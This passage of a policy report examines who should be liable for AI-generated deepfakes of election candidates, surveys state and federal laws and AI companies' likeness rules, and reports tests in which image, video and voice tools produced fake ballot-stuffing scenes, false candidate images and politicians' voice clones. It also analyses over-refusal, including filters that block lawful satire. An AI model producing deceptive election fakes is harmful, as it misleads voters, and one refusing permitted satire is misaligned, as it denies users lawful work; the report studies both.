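Each violation carries a penalty of $5,000 a day. A 2025 amendment delayed the start date from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the EU's similar duty on suppliers began to apply.

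In case B, the campaign could decline the visible label, but the hidden one would still help an investigator connect the ad to a company's software. The company would not be liable for the invented confession if it had marked the file properly. The Act does little about smaller services, so a campaign that wants to avoid a mark could use one of those.

Tennessee's 2024 likeness statute goes further by allowing suits against a company that distributes software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorization. A general video generator should be safe, but a website offering ready-made voices of named politicians might not be. Voice-cloning services fall between the two because they are designed to copy a particular voice, but whether the copying is lawful depends on the voice owner's consent.

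The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in April 2025 that has not become law, would create a similar national rule. It would make companies liable for products that are designed primarily to make unauthorized digital replicas of particular people, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for that purpose. It would shield the makers of other tools from secondary liability. The Act would count as an intellectual property law under Section 230, so online services could not use that section to defeat claims under the Act. Its exceptions for news, commentary, criticism, satire and parody would cover many uses of a politician's likeness.

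### Federal proposals to shield developers and override state laws

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. The House version exempted laws that carry criminal penalties, so it might have spared Minnesota's criminal ban on election deepfakes while blocking civil disclosure rules such as Colorado's.

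President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that burden AI development and to bar states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. In the same proposal, it supported federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas, with exceptions for parody and news. Under that approach, a state could still punish the consultant in case A but could not fine the company that trained the voice model.

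Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how the systems work. This protection would probably not cover a fake made by a campaign consultant, who needs no professional licence. The AI LEAD Act, proposed by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers over defective design.

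As of early December 2026, Congress is not known to have passed any of these measures. State laws on AI tools therefore remain enforceable unless a court blocks them, as the Eighth Circuit has done in Minnesota.

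## Where should liability fall among developers, deployers and users?

American law currently leaves most of the liability for a faked candidate with whoever publishes the fake, and seldom reaches the company that made the tool. Legal scholars, civil-liberties groups and campaigners for AI regulation disagree about whether that is right. Four questions help to compare their answers:

- Who knew what the fake was for?
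- Who could see the content, and who knew whether the candidate had agreed and who would receive it?
- Who could have stopped it, and how much lawful speech would that have cost?
- Whom can a court find, and who can pay?

In case A, the consultant who ordered the cloned-voice call giving the wrong voting day knew the purpose, the script, the audience and the lack of consent. But he may disappear or refuse to pay. The voice-cloning company has an address and a bank account, but it saw only an audio clip and a script.

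### Blaming the user alone

Chiacchiaro (2025), in *Generative AI and Electoral Communications*, puts "Target Uses and Users" first among several near-term recommendations. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2023), in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, describe a similar option for copyright law. Courts could treat generative AI as a creative tool like Photoshop and hold only users liable, with an exception for services geared to produce unlawful material. They note that this might be unfair to users who did not choose to copy the training data. That problem hardly arises with a faked candidate, because the user requested the likeness.

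User liability also does the least damage to lawful speech. If only the person who publishes a harmful fake is liable, AI companies have no legal reason to refuse requests for fakes meant as jokes. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), a digital rights group, warned that heavy restrictions on generative images would harm free expression and soon conflict with the First Amendment.

The main objection to holding users liable is that suing them often achieves nothing. *Deepfake Liability* (Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky, 2026) argues that many are anonymous or abroad, and that teenagers are usually "judgment proof", meaning they have no money to collect. But the article is mainly about sexual deepfakes, which teenagers often make of their classmates. Political fakes frequently come from campaigns and outside groups with budgets and registered addresses. In case B, the ad with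 the invented bribe confession, the sponsor's name appears on screen.

The objection is much stronger for robocalls and anonymous posts. Steve Kramer, who ordered the fake Biden calls, is not known to have paid anything, even though investigators identified him within weeks. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that proving intent can also be difficult. It cites the 2023 conviction of Douglass Mackey, whose posts told Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy.

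### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea of the "cheapest cost avoider". The Point's *Why Meta should shoulder the burden of stopping deep fake adverts* (2026) sums it up as putting liability on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. People who accept this principle still disagree about how it applies to AI tools.

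The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues against making AI providers liable when customers break securities law, because a financial firm that uses a general model is better placed to prevent the violation. An online discussion, *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, distinguishes error from malice. A manufacturer can often prevent errors easily, because one design change saves every user from having to be careful all the time. But a malicious user can avoid the harm simply by not causing it, while the manufacturer has to outwit someone who will adapt to each new safeguard.

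Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues instead argue for holding developers liable, because individual users cannot change how a tool works, but its maker can change it for everyone. They compare a company that releases an unsafe tool to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground, who can be liable even though another person pulls the trigger. They don't expect safeguards to stop determined users, but they think a little extra effort, which they call friction, would deter most people who make harmful fakes casually.

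Both sides are partly right, because "prevent" can mean being able to avoid the harm or being moved by the law to avoid it. The consultant in case A could avoid the harm at no cost, but the threat of liability will stop him only if he expects to pay. If he doesn't, then of the parties that will respond to the law, the company may be able to prevent the harm at the lowest cost. But friction such as an extra form works best on impulsive teenagers, and is unlikely to stop a consultant who writes a script, buys a voter list and hires a calling firm.

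Where liability should fall also depends on which precaution the law requires. Requiring the candidate's consent before cloning a voice would prevent case A, but it would also stop parodists from using the service, because politicians rarely agree to be ridiculed. Keeping records of who made each file would restrict less speech, but it would also prevent less impersonation.

### Reasonable care or strict liability

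Many advocates of regulation want companies to share responsibility. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024) proposes that developers should be liable for negligence if they fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from creating deepfakes. It would extend that liability to companies that provide models or computing power without monitoring their use, and make users criminally and civilly liable. *Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI, would require developers to show that users cannot easily get around their safeguards. Claims Journal (2024) reported that an open letter with the same title, organized by the AI researcher Andrew Critch and signed by Yoshua Bengio, called for more regulation. Lui and Miglionico support shared liability for deepfake financial scams.

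Strict liability goes further, making a company pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. According to *Acting with AI* (2026), David Vladeck argued in 2014 that advanced AI systems fit so badly with the law on people acting for others that strict liability might be the only stable rule. Phillip Morgan developed a related position in 2023. Both address harm that is hard to attribute to a particular person's fault. A faked candidate is a simpler problem because somebody usually asked for exactly what the tool produced. *Acting with AI* itself suggests strict or product liability for AI that works as a bounded tool and causes harm through a defect. The voice tool in case A worked correctly, so the only possible defect is a missing safeguard.

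The difference between the two rules matters for satire. Suppose a company earns $1.25 for each politician's voice it clones, and the average clone causes $2 of harm because a few customers seriously misuse theirs. Checking each customer's identity and script would cost $1 and cut the average harm to 50 cents.

Under a negligence rule, the company should make the check, because $1 of precaution avoids $1.50 of harm. It then owes nothing for the remaining 50 cents of harm and keeps 25 cents per clone. Under strict liability, it makes the same check but also pays for the remaining harm, so it loses 25 cents per clone and will probably stop offering politicians' voices, even to parodists. A defender of strict liability could reply that a product should disappear if its revenue can't cover the harm it causes. That is a good argument against a faulty toaster, but political satire also benefits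 people who never pay the toolmaker.

A negligence rule is hard to apply here because nobody can put a price on a lost vote. Companies unsure what a jury will consider reasonable may refuse too many requests. This could happen even without a lawsuit. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024) suggests that companies that can't yet tell deceptive realistic media from the harmless kind may want to prohibit such content more broadly for now.

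The opposite mistake is to excuse companies too easily. A developer may argue that a user who got around its safeguards broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) would allow that defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, meaning skilled attempts to defeat a model's restrictions, so that companies do not benefit from having weak safeguards. The consultant in case A may not have needed a jailbreak.

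*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws.

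Developer liability is popular. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites polling in which 84% of respondents said companies should be liable when their models generate fake political content, and 4% said they should not. But respondents were not asked to weigh a company's blame against the user's, or to consider the effect on satire.

### Protecting companies that take set precautions

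A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. This addresses the main complaint about negligence, which is that companies can't know in advance what they have to do. It matters most to small developers, who can budget for a list of precautions but not for an unlimited number of lawsuits.

Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues propose that courts treat a tool as defectively designed if it lacks basic, cost-effective safeguards, and that courts protect companies that include them. For sexual deepfakes, they want tools to produce output that investigators can trace to its creator and to limit the depiction of identifiable people. A company could, for example, accept only text prompts and refuse uploaded photographs. Part of their evidence that tracing is practical is that the video company Synthesia keeps a record of every video made with its system.

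They doubt that courts would apply the same liability to political deepfakes, because political speech has strong constitutional protection and no specific person suffers "harm to democracy". This argument is convincing for the voters in case A, but less so for case B, where the candidate is an obvious victim. They hope that safeguards against sexual deepfakes will also reduce political ones. Tracing might do this, but a ban on uploaded photographs would do little to protect famous politicians, because a model trained on thousands of pictures of a president can generate his likeness from his name alone. The ban would help a candidate for a county board more.

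The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) contains a very different safe harbour. Like the 2025 version, it protects toolmakers whose products are not built or sold for copying specific people without authorization. Even a company whose product is meant for such copying is liable only if it knows this or deliberately avoids finding out. The bill requires nothing of general toolmakers in return, so the voice-cloning service in case A would be protected even if it kept no records. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in June, with support from Hollywood, the recording industry and major technology firms, according to S&P Global (2026).

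If companies are liable only for misuse they know about, they have a reason not to look for it. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, oppose blanket immunity for AI and urge lawmakers to consider what design choices their rules encourage. A safe harbour with conditions creates better incentives. For hosted tools that clone real people, the conditions could be checking customers' identities, keeping records for a fixed period, marking the output and acting quickly on complaints. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues quote a similar list from Bloomberg Law.

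These conditions also burden satirists. The citizen who makes the parking ticket parody in case C might fear a local official who can identify them, and that fear is reasonable given the accusation that a sheriff pursued a Texas activist over a meme. Companies should therefore release such records only under a court order, and the law should require such records only for realistic copies of real people.

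### Anonymous users

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, includes a scenario in which a fan clones an influencer's voice to make fake kidnapping messages and shares them online. The fan makes one recording with a general AI tool and the others with older, non-AI software. A scammer downloads them and tricks the influencer's husband into paying $100,000. The police cannot tell which recording the scammer played. They never find the scammer, so the couple sue the fan and the company behind the AI tool.

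The study proposes joint and several liability for negligent deployers and users, so a victim could collect the full amount from either. This helps when one defendant has no money, but a company that was 5% at fault could have to pay everything. The study accepts that this could be a heavy burden for small developers. Victims may not benefit either, since a small company can go bankrupt, as the voice company Lovo did. For political fakes, a better rule would limit a careless deployer's liability to its own share of the fault, with a cap based on its revenue.

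A company that took proper care should not be liable just because the user is anonymous. The service in case A should share liability if it accepted an untraceable customer and kept no records, because its carelessness helped him escape. It should not be liable if it followed the required precautions and he used a stolen identity.

### Open-weight models

When the consultant runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there may be no deployer and nobody else sees the script. Tech Brew (2024) reported that opponents of developer liability argue that open-source developers do not control who uses their software. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues suggest shifting liability to whoever removes the safeguards, or protecting developers whose licences forbid removing them. Such a licence is easy to write, but it will not stop someone already willing to deceive voters.

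In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) use an economic model of AI errors and find that making the operators of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. By the same reasoning, there is little point in making the developer of a general open-weight model pay for a robocall it cannot detect. The developer could still have duties it can perform before release, such as building in a hidden mark, as the EU requires of suppliers.

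Telephone companies and platforms then become more important, because the fake still has to reach voters through them. After the fake Biden calls, the only known substantial payment came from a phone company, Lingo Telecom.

### Companies that advertise politicians' voices

The argument for liability is strongest when a deployer offers a menu of named politicians or celebrities. The deployer chose the names, knows whether each person agreed, and can remove a voice without affecting customers who use other voices. It cannot claim to offer a neutral tool like Photoshop. If it advertises the voices as a way to deceive people, it also knows their intended use.

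A site may still offer a candidate's voice for honest parody, and the NO FAKES Act excludes replicas used in genuine satire. The law should therefore treat a site that sells obvious caricatures more leniently than one that promises voters won't notice the voice is fake.

### An allocation for the three cases

The table combines these arguments. "Precautions" means the safe-harbour conditions for hosted tools. The developer is liable only if it also runs the service, promotes deceptive uses or fails to meet its own duties, such as marking.

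| | Known user, ordinary hosted tool | Anonymous user, ordinary hosted tool | Open-weight model | Deployer advertises the candidate's voice or face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: robocall with the wrong voting day | The consultant; the deployer owes a share only if it skipped the precautions | The deployer owes a capped share if it skipped the precautions | The consultant alone | The consultant and the deployer |
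| Case B: labelled ad with an invented confession | The campaign, if the ad is unlawful despite its label | Unlikely for a broadcast ad; online, the same as case A if the fake is unlawful | The campaign, on the same condition | The campaign, on the same condition; the deployer for selling the likeness without consent |
| Case C: captioned parody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody for the parody; the deployer only if it promotes deceptive copies |

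In case A, phone companies should also be liable for breaking their own rules, regardless of which tool the consultant used. Case B shows why deployers should have limited duties. A video company cannot easily decide whether a label is big enough or whether an ad is criticism. Judges have disagreed on these questions. The campaign, however, can get legal advice before it buys the airtime.

The best-supported arrangement makes the user or sponsor mainly liable, requires deployers that run hosted services to take a few specified precautions, and sets stricter rules for companies that sell particular people's likenesses. The case for holding the sponsor mainly liable is strong when the sponsor is known and can pay damages, as in most campaign advertising. The case for stricter rules for companies that advertise unauthorized voices is also strong, though it rests more on what those companies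 know and control than on evidence from elections.

The case for the deployer's duties is weaker. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools quickly changed what Grok would do, but software has much more trouble recognizing a fake confession than a nude image. Legal duties can also drive companies away from lawful political content, as the EU's advertising rules did.

Better evidence could change this allocation. If investigators found that most deceptive election fakes came from open-weight models, precautions at hosted services would achieve little, and governments should concentrate on phone companies and platforms. If companies with a safe harbour still refused large amounts of labelled parody, lawmakers should limit deployers' duties to record-keeping. A successful collection suit against Kramer, followed by fewer calls like his, would strengthen the argument for holding only users liable.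 Researchers could also test identity checks by comparing how often people report voice-cloning abuse before and after a service introduces the checks.

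## Which requests for a candidate's likeness should a model refuse?

AI companies largely decide for themselves which requests to refuse, because few laws stop them from making a convincing fake for a customer and they are free to turn down lawful satire. Their rules differ considerably, and testers keep finding that their tools produce content the rules seem to forbid.

### What the companies allow

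In January 2024, OpenAI said its image generator would "decline requests that ask for image generation of real people, including candidates", as Kayser-Bril reports in *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases*, written for the research group AlgorithmWatch. In 2025, OpenAI relaxed its restrictions for ChatGPT's images, and public figures must now fill out a form to opt out, according to CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025).

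OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) now forbid using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That wording combines the law's two main concerns, consent and deception, and does not rule out an obvious caricature. The company also bans impersonation, political campaigning and attempts to discourage voting. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale, and apply to every user. A campaign may ask for help with a speech that a person will deliver, but not for robocalls, fake endorsements or deceptive synthetic media. A candidate therefore can't use OpenAI's tools for a robocall in her own cloned voice, even though American telephone law allows such calls to supporters who have agreed to receive them.

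In October 2026 OpenAI began producing cartoons instead of realistic pictures when users request images that depict election interference or may discourage voting, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also supports Senator Klobuchar's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would put the legal duty on people who distribute fakes.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has also loosened its rules on campaigning. Anthropic (2024) prohibited using Claude to promote any candidate, party or issue. By April 2026, it counted creating campaign content as a legitimate request in its tests (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). It still bans deceptive campaigns, misleading information about voting, and fake digital content meant to influence political discourse.

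The image generator Midjourney has one of the broadest written rules. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid images made for political campaigns or meant to influence an election, and also "offensive or inflammatory images of celebrities or public figures". Read literally, that would cover much ordinary political cartooning. Google has said much less about its limits. In September 2026 Richardson announced extra protections against misleading election images without explaining which requests they affect.

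ElevenLabs, whose software cloned Biden's voice for the New Hampshire calls, uses several overlapping checks. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026) describes No Go Voices, which screens uploaded samples and is designed to block the voices of candidates, officials and celebrities. Another check compares the sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. ElevenLabs can also trace audio to the account that made it. In January 2024 the company allowed clones of politicians if listeners could clearly tell that the clip was a parody, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). Blocking the sample can't make an exception for parody, because the user hasn't yet typed what the clone will say. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) treats even a failed attempt to break the rules as a violation.

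For Meta AI and Grok, the best evidence is what the tools do when somebody asks.

### What independent tests found

In October 2025 Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked six AI generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other public figures at a protest. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that Grok attempted all of them and that Meta AI declined only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT made about half the images, including those of JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Sora, OpenAI's video app, showed only people who had opted in. The test measured how freely the tools depict public figures, which is only loosely related to deception. A picture of a senator at a protest she never attended may do no harm.

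NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, ran a test closer to what election laws cover. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new image generator produced images supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. NewsGuard had earlier tested several tools with 20 prompts each, using false claims about major news events in general. OpenAI's DALL-E produced images supporting the claims twice, Midjourney nine times and Grok 16 times. Because the two tests covered different kinds of claims, the difference between OpenAI's results is not an exact measure of change, but it fits the company's move away from refusing all requests to depict real people.

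The Brennan Center's tests in 2026 focused on fake evidence about voting. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that six chatbots consistently declined to endorse false claims about elections in writing. But every image, video and audio tool the researchers tried produced convincing false material, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, a fake federal memo and a fictitious raid on a voter registration drive. None of the examples Ahmed describes shows a candidate.

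The researchers repeated their image tests in October and found that only one company had made real safety improvements (Ahmed and Doyle, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, 2026). Ahmed credits OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had switched to cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. Google's Gemini made more realistic images than before and dropped its visible watermark but kept an invisible one (EconoTimes, *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards*, 2026).

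OpenAI did best on fake ballots in the same month that NewsGuard found OpenAI's generator would make false images of candidates. This is probably because the cartoon rule covers election interference and discouraging voters, but not invented scenes that embarrass a candidate.

Video tools have had similar problems. Rubinson and Chomnalez (2025) found in *OpenAI's Sora* that Sora 2 made realistic videos supporting false claims for 16 of 20 prompts in October 2025.

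The main evidence on politicians' voices is the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), which tested six tools. Speechify and PlayHT performed worst, failing to prevent a single convincing clone in 40 attempts each. ElevenLabs was the only tool that recognized and blocked American and British politicians, but it missed major EU politicians. No comparable test of candidates' voices in 2026 is widely known, so the evidence for ElevenLabs's newer checks comes mainly from the company.

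### How often do tools refuse harmless requests?

Researchers have measured wrongful refusals much less than harmful outputs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reports that four image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 tests in 2024, but a tool that refused every request would have scored 0%, the best possible result. NewsGuard's tests have the same limitation, because they don't measure how often a tool turns away satirists, reporters and teachers.

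There is some anecdotal evidence of over-refusal. In 2024 Midjourney, which was about to block images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, refused to show the two men shaking hands, according to GZERO Media's *Midjourney quiets down politics*. Its chief executive, David Holz, said he didn't want to "spend all of my time trying to police political speech", according to PBS's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump*. OpenAI said it had rejected more than 250,000 requests for images of the two main parties' presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Some of those users surely wanted to deceive people, but OpenAI did not say how many requests were harmless.

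Anthropic's election test is better designed because it pairs 300 harmful requests with 300 legitimate ones and counts both harmful requests answered and legitimate ones refused. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.8% of the time. The test covers elections in general, and Anthropic gives no separate result for satire or candidates' likenesses. There is no widely known published figure for how often image or voice tools refuse satire, news or educational uses of a candidate's likeness.

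### What a model can tell from a request

A person can describe a lawful parody and an illegal attack ad in almost the same words. Much of the legal difference depends on what happens after the tool delivers the file.

| Fact | Can the model usually tell? | Why it matters legally |
|---|---|---|
| Who the person is | Yes for famous politicians, often no for local candidates | Likeness laws protect particular people, and some deepfake laws cover only candidates |
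| Whether the result looks real | Yes, since the model produces it | Most deepfake laws cover only realistic content |
| Whether the candidate really said the words | Sometimes, by searching for the quotation | Falsity in defamation; deception in deepfake laws |
| Whether voting instructions are wrong | Usually, by checking official information | Bans on false voting information |
| Whether the candidate agreed | No, except through a live voice check | Likeness laws and some deepfake laws, such as Minnesota's |
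| Who the user works for and what they intend | Only from what the user writes | Intent to injure or deceive; the federal ban on posing as another campaign |
| When and where the user will publish | No | Election windows and publication offences |
| Whether a label will stay on the file | No | Disclosure laws |

A model that knows the election date may still be unable to apply an election window, because a user in Texas can make a video in June and release it in October. Even if the user honestly promises to keep a label on the video, a stranger may repost it without one, as happened to the parody with the faked Harris voice.

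Realism is the one element the company controls completely. If the output is an obvious drawing, most election deepfake laws won't apply to it, regardless of state or date, and the company doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. This is a strong practical argument for cartoons. But a cartoon that gives the wrong voting day can still keep people at home, so OpenAI's ban on discouraging voters applies to cartoons too.

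### Five ways to design the safeguard

The simplest design is a list of people whom the tool won't depict. A list is easy to run, treats all parties alike, and doesn't require anyone at the company to judge whether a request is really a joke. But such lists are short compared with the number of candidates. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* mentions hundreds of blocked political figures and celebrities, while the University of Washington researchers counted 12,977 candidates in American general elections over three years. The missing names are probably those of local candidates, who would also find it hardest to get a correction into the news. Blocking by name would also create problems in Alaska, where a Senate challenger had the same name as the incumbent. And a list stops candidates from using their own likenesses, as Andrew Cuomo did in a 2025 New York mayoral campaign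 ad that showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows.

A company can instead filter each request by its content. This follows the law more closely and leaves room for satire, but the company has to write a workable rule and apply it consistently. In the Brennan Center's first tests, one version of ChatGPT refused to supply a fake Homeland Security memo without a mark showing that it was fictional, while the faster version supplied one without the mark. OpenAI has since fixed this. Some tools refuse only part of a request. Runway's video tool produced a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed thinks an outright refusal is sometimes better, because people can easily undo such changes.

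Turning realistic scenes into cartoons is a version of the same approach. It restricts less speech than blocking requests and still allows most political commentary. It mainly hurts people with a good reason to want realism, such as a documentary maker recreating an undisputed event that nobody filmed.

Proof of consent works best for voices, because a company can ask the speaker to read a few sentences live. Sora's opt-in system applies a similar idea to faces. A consent rule closely matches likeness law and gives the company a yes-or-no question. However, three of the six voice tools tested in 2024 required users to upload a specific statement before cloning a voice, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate still found the safeguards at all six companies insufficient or nonexistent.

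A consent rule also allows flattering fakes and blocks most parody, and some companies don't rely on consent alone. During the 2024 New Hampshire campaign, OpenAI removed the developer of a chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, citing both campaigning and the lack of consent, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Bans Developer Of Bot That Impersonated US Congressman Dean Phillips*. The music company LANDR bans impersonating candidates and copying a voice without consent in separate rules of its *Prohibited Use Policy for Generative AI Services*.

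A tool can also fulfil the request and mark the result as AI-generated. OpenAI now adds both signed metadata and Google's invisible SynthID watermark to its images, so that one may survive if the other doesn't. This approach blocks no lawful speech, but it helps only people who check the file. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) found that Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini failed to recognize Sora videos without watermarks as AI-made 95%, 92.5% and 78% of the time. A visible label reaches more viewers until somebody removes it. On a phone call, a label helps only if it is spoken in the recording.

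Keeping records lets investigators find the person who made a fake. ElevenLabs had banned the account behind the fake Biden audio by 27 January 2024, six days after the calls. That was fast for an investigation, but the primary had taken place four days earlier. Records probably deter a campaign consultant with a reputation and money to lose more than an anonymous troll. They also put satirists at risk, so companies should keep them only for realistic copies of real people and release them only under a court order.

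No single design handles both the robocall in case A and the parody in case C well. A reasonable combination would refuse requests for false voting instructions and fake endorsements, turn other realistic invented scenes of candidates into obvious illustrations, require a live check before cloning a voice, mark all output and keep limited records.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool receives 10,000 requests for candidates' likenesses, of which 100 (1%) are meant to deceive voters and 9,900 are lawful. The company can choose between two filters.

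| | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses this share of deceptive requests | 95% | 80% |
| Refuses this share of lawful requests | 10% | 1% |
| Fakes stopped | 95 | 80 |
| Fakes produced | 5 | 20 |
| Lawful requests refused | 990 | 99 |
| Deceptive share of all refusals | 8.8% | 44.7% |

The strict filter stops 15 more fakes but refuses 891 more lawful requests, or about 59 for each extra fake it stops. More than nine in ten of the requests it refuses are lawful. Refusing every request for a candidate's likeness would stop all 100 fakes but also block all 9,900 lawful requests.

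The result depends heavily on what share of requests are deceptive. If 10% were, the strict filter would stop 150 more fakes but refuse 810 more lawful requests, or about five for each additional fake stopped. Companies could estimate this share from their logs but haven't published it, so outsiders can't tell which filter would be better.

If a model makes no mistakes on 300 legitimate requests, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is the lenient filter's error rate, which means 99 wrongful refusals in this example. A company that wants to know how it treats satirists needs a much larger test made up of satire.

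The harm from a single fake also varies. A robocall that gives the wrong voting day in a candidate's cloned voice can keep thousands of people from voting, and very few honest users need to make one. A strict filter therefore makes sense for voting instructions, but less sense for pictures of politicians in embarrassing situations, which are often jokes or commentary.

### Eleven requests and recommended responses

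These recommendations assume a hosted tool that adds a hidden mark to everything it makes. Some go beyond what American law requires, because the company can't know how the user will publish the file.

| Request | Recommended response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clone a candidate's voice for a call saying the vote has moved to Thursday (case A) | Refuse, and give the correct date | The call could cost people their vote, and neither a label nor consent would fix that |
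| The candidate's own campaign wants a call in her cloned voice with the correct polling hours | Make it after a live voice check, with a spoken AI disclosure | She agrees and the information is true |
| A realistic hidden-camera video of a candidate admitting a bribe, with a small label (case B) | Refuse the realistic scene; offer a narrated ad based on documented evidence, or a cartoon | The confession is invented, and the label may not survive |
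| A realistic video of a candidate reading his own old posts | Show the posts as text, with a narrator | The words are real but the performance isn't |
| A realistic picture of a candidate endorsing a rival, with no evidence that she did | Refuse | Voters would take it as her own choice |
| A campaign wants a realistic video of its candidate rescuing a child from a flood that never happened | Offer an obvious animation | His consent doesn't protect voters |
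| A realistic photograph of a candidate at a protest, with no explanation | Make an illustration | The model may not know whether he attended, and a drawing is unlikely to pass as evidence |
| A teacher wants a deepfake of a senator for a lesson on misinformation | Make a realistic one of an invented politician | Students learn the same thing, and nobody can use the file against the senator |
| A reporter wants "FALSE" stamped across a fake that is already circulating | Help | Debunking a fake often means showing it |
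| A video of a candidate on a throne of parking tickets, singing about fines (case C) | Make it | No sensible viewer would believe it |
| A cartoon of a candidate with an enormous head, juggling broken promises | Make it without a visible label | It's plainly a caricature |

Refusing the bribe video is the most debatable of these refusals. With the right label, the ad would be legal under Colorado's election law, so a company that refuses it is restricting political speech that the state permits. But the campaign loses fairly little, only the ability to make its accusation look like a confession. It can still accuse the candidate of corruption in its own words, show the documents and hire an actor who looks nothing like him.

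The request for a candidate reading his own posts comes from the Republican ad about James Talarico. A company could reasonably allow an exact reading with a large label. But Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the AI-generated Talarico responding to one of the lines with "So true. So true." If he never wrote that, the ad added an invented remark to the genuine posts. A tool that checks each quotation could catch such an addition but would have trouble judging whether a smug delivery changes the meaning, a problem that showing the posts as on-screen text avoids.

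Turning the protest photograph into a drawing may annoy a user who knows the candidate was there, but that is acceptable because real photographs of the event probably exist. Montana's political flyers with altered photographs of legislators would also have worked as drawings, because their purpose was to criticize the legislators' votes.

Companies should also check that these responses don't depend on the candidate's party. They can send the same request with a Republican's name and then a Democrat's, and compare the results. A filter that protects one party's candidates more than the other's would have the effect American judges feared from several of the state laws, whether or not the company intended it.

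### Open-weight models and the limits of refusal

When one model refuses a request, the user can still turn to other tools. The consultant in case A can hire a human mimic or switch to an open-weight voice model, which may not block any voices or check for consent. Campaigns can also make realistic video with freely available generators like those used to make the CivicBench clips.

Even among hosted tools, a determined user whom a strict company refuses may switch to a more permissive one. Suppose 80% of the deceptive users whom a filter refuses make the same fake elsewhere. In the calculation above, the strict filter would then prevent only three more fakes than the lenient one and would still refuse 891 more lawful requests, or 297 for each extra fake prevented.

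Refusals work best on casual users, who may be many of the people who post political fakes, though nobody has published a good estimate of how many. As open-weight tools become easier to use, refusals will prevent fewer fakes while hindering satirists just as much, which weakens the argument for a strict filter on ordinary political images. Easier tools hardly affect the argument for refusing requests for false voting instructions, because almost nobody has a lawful reason to make them.
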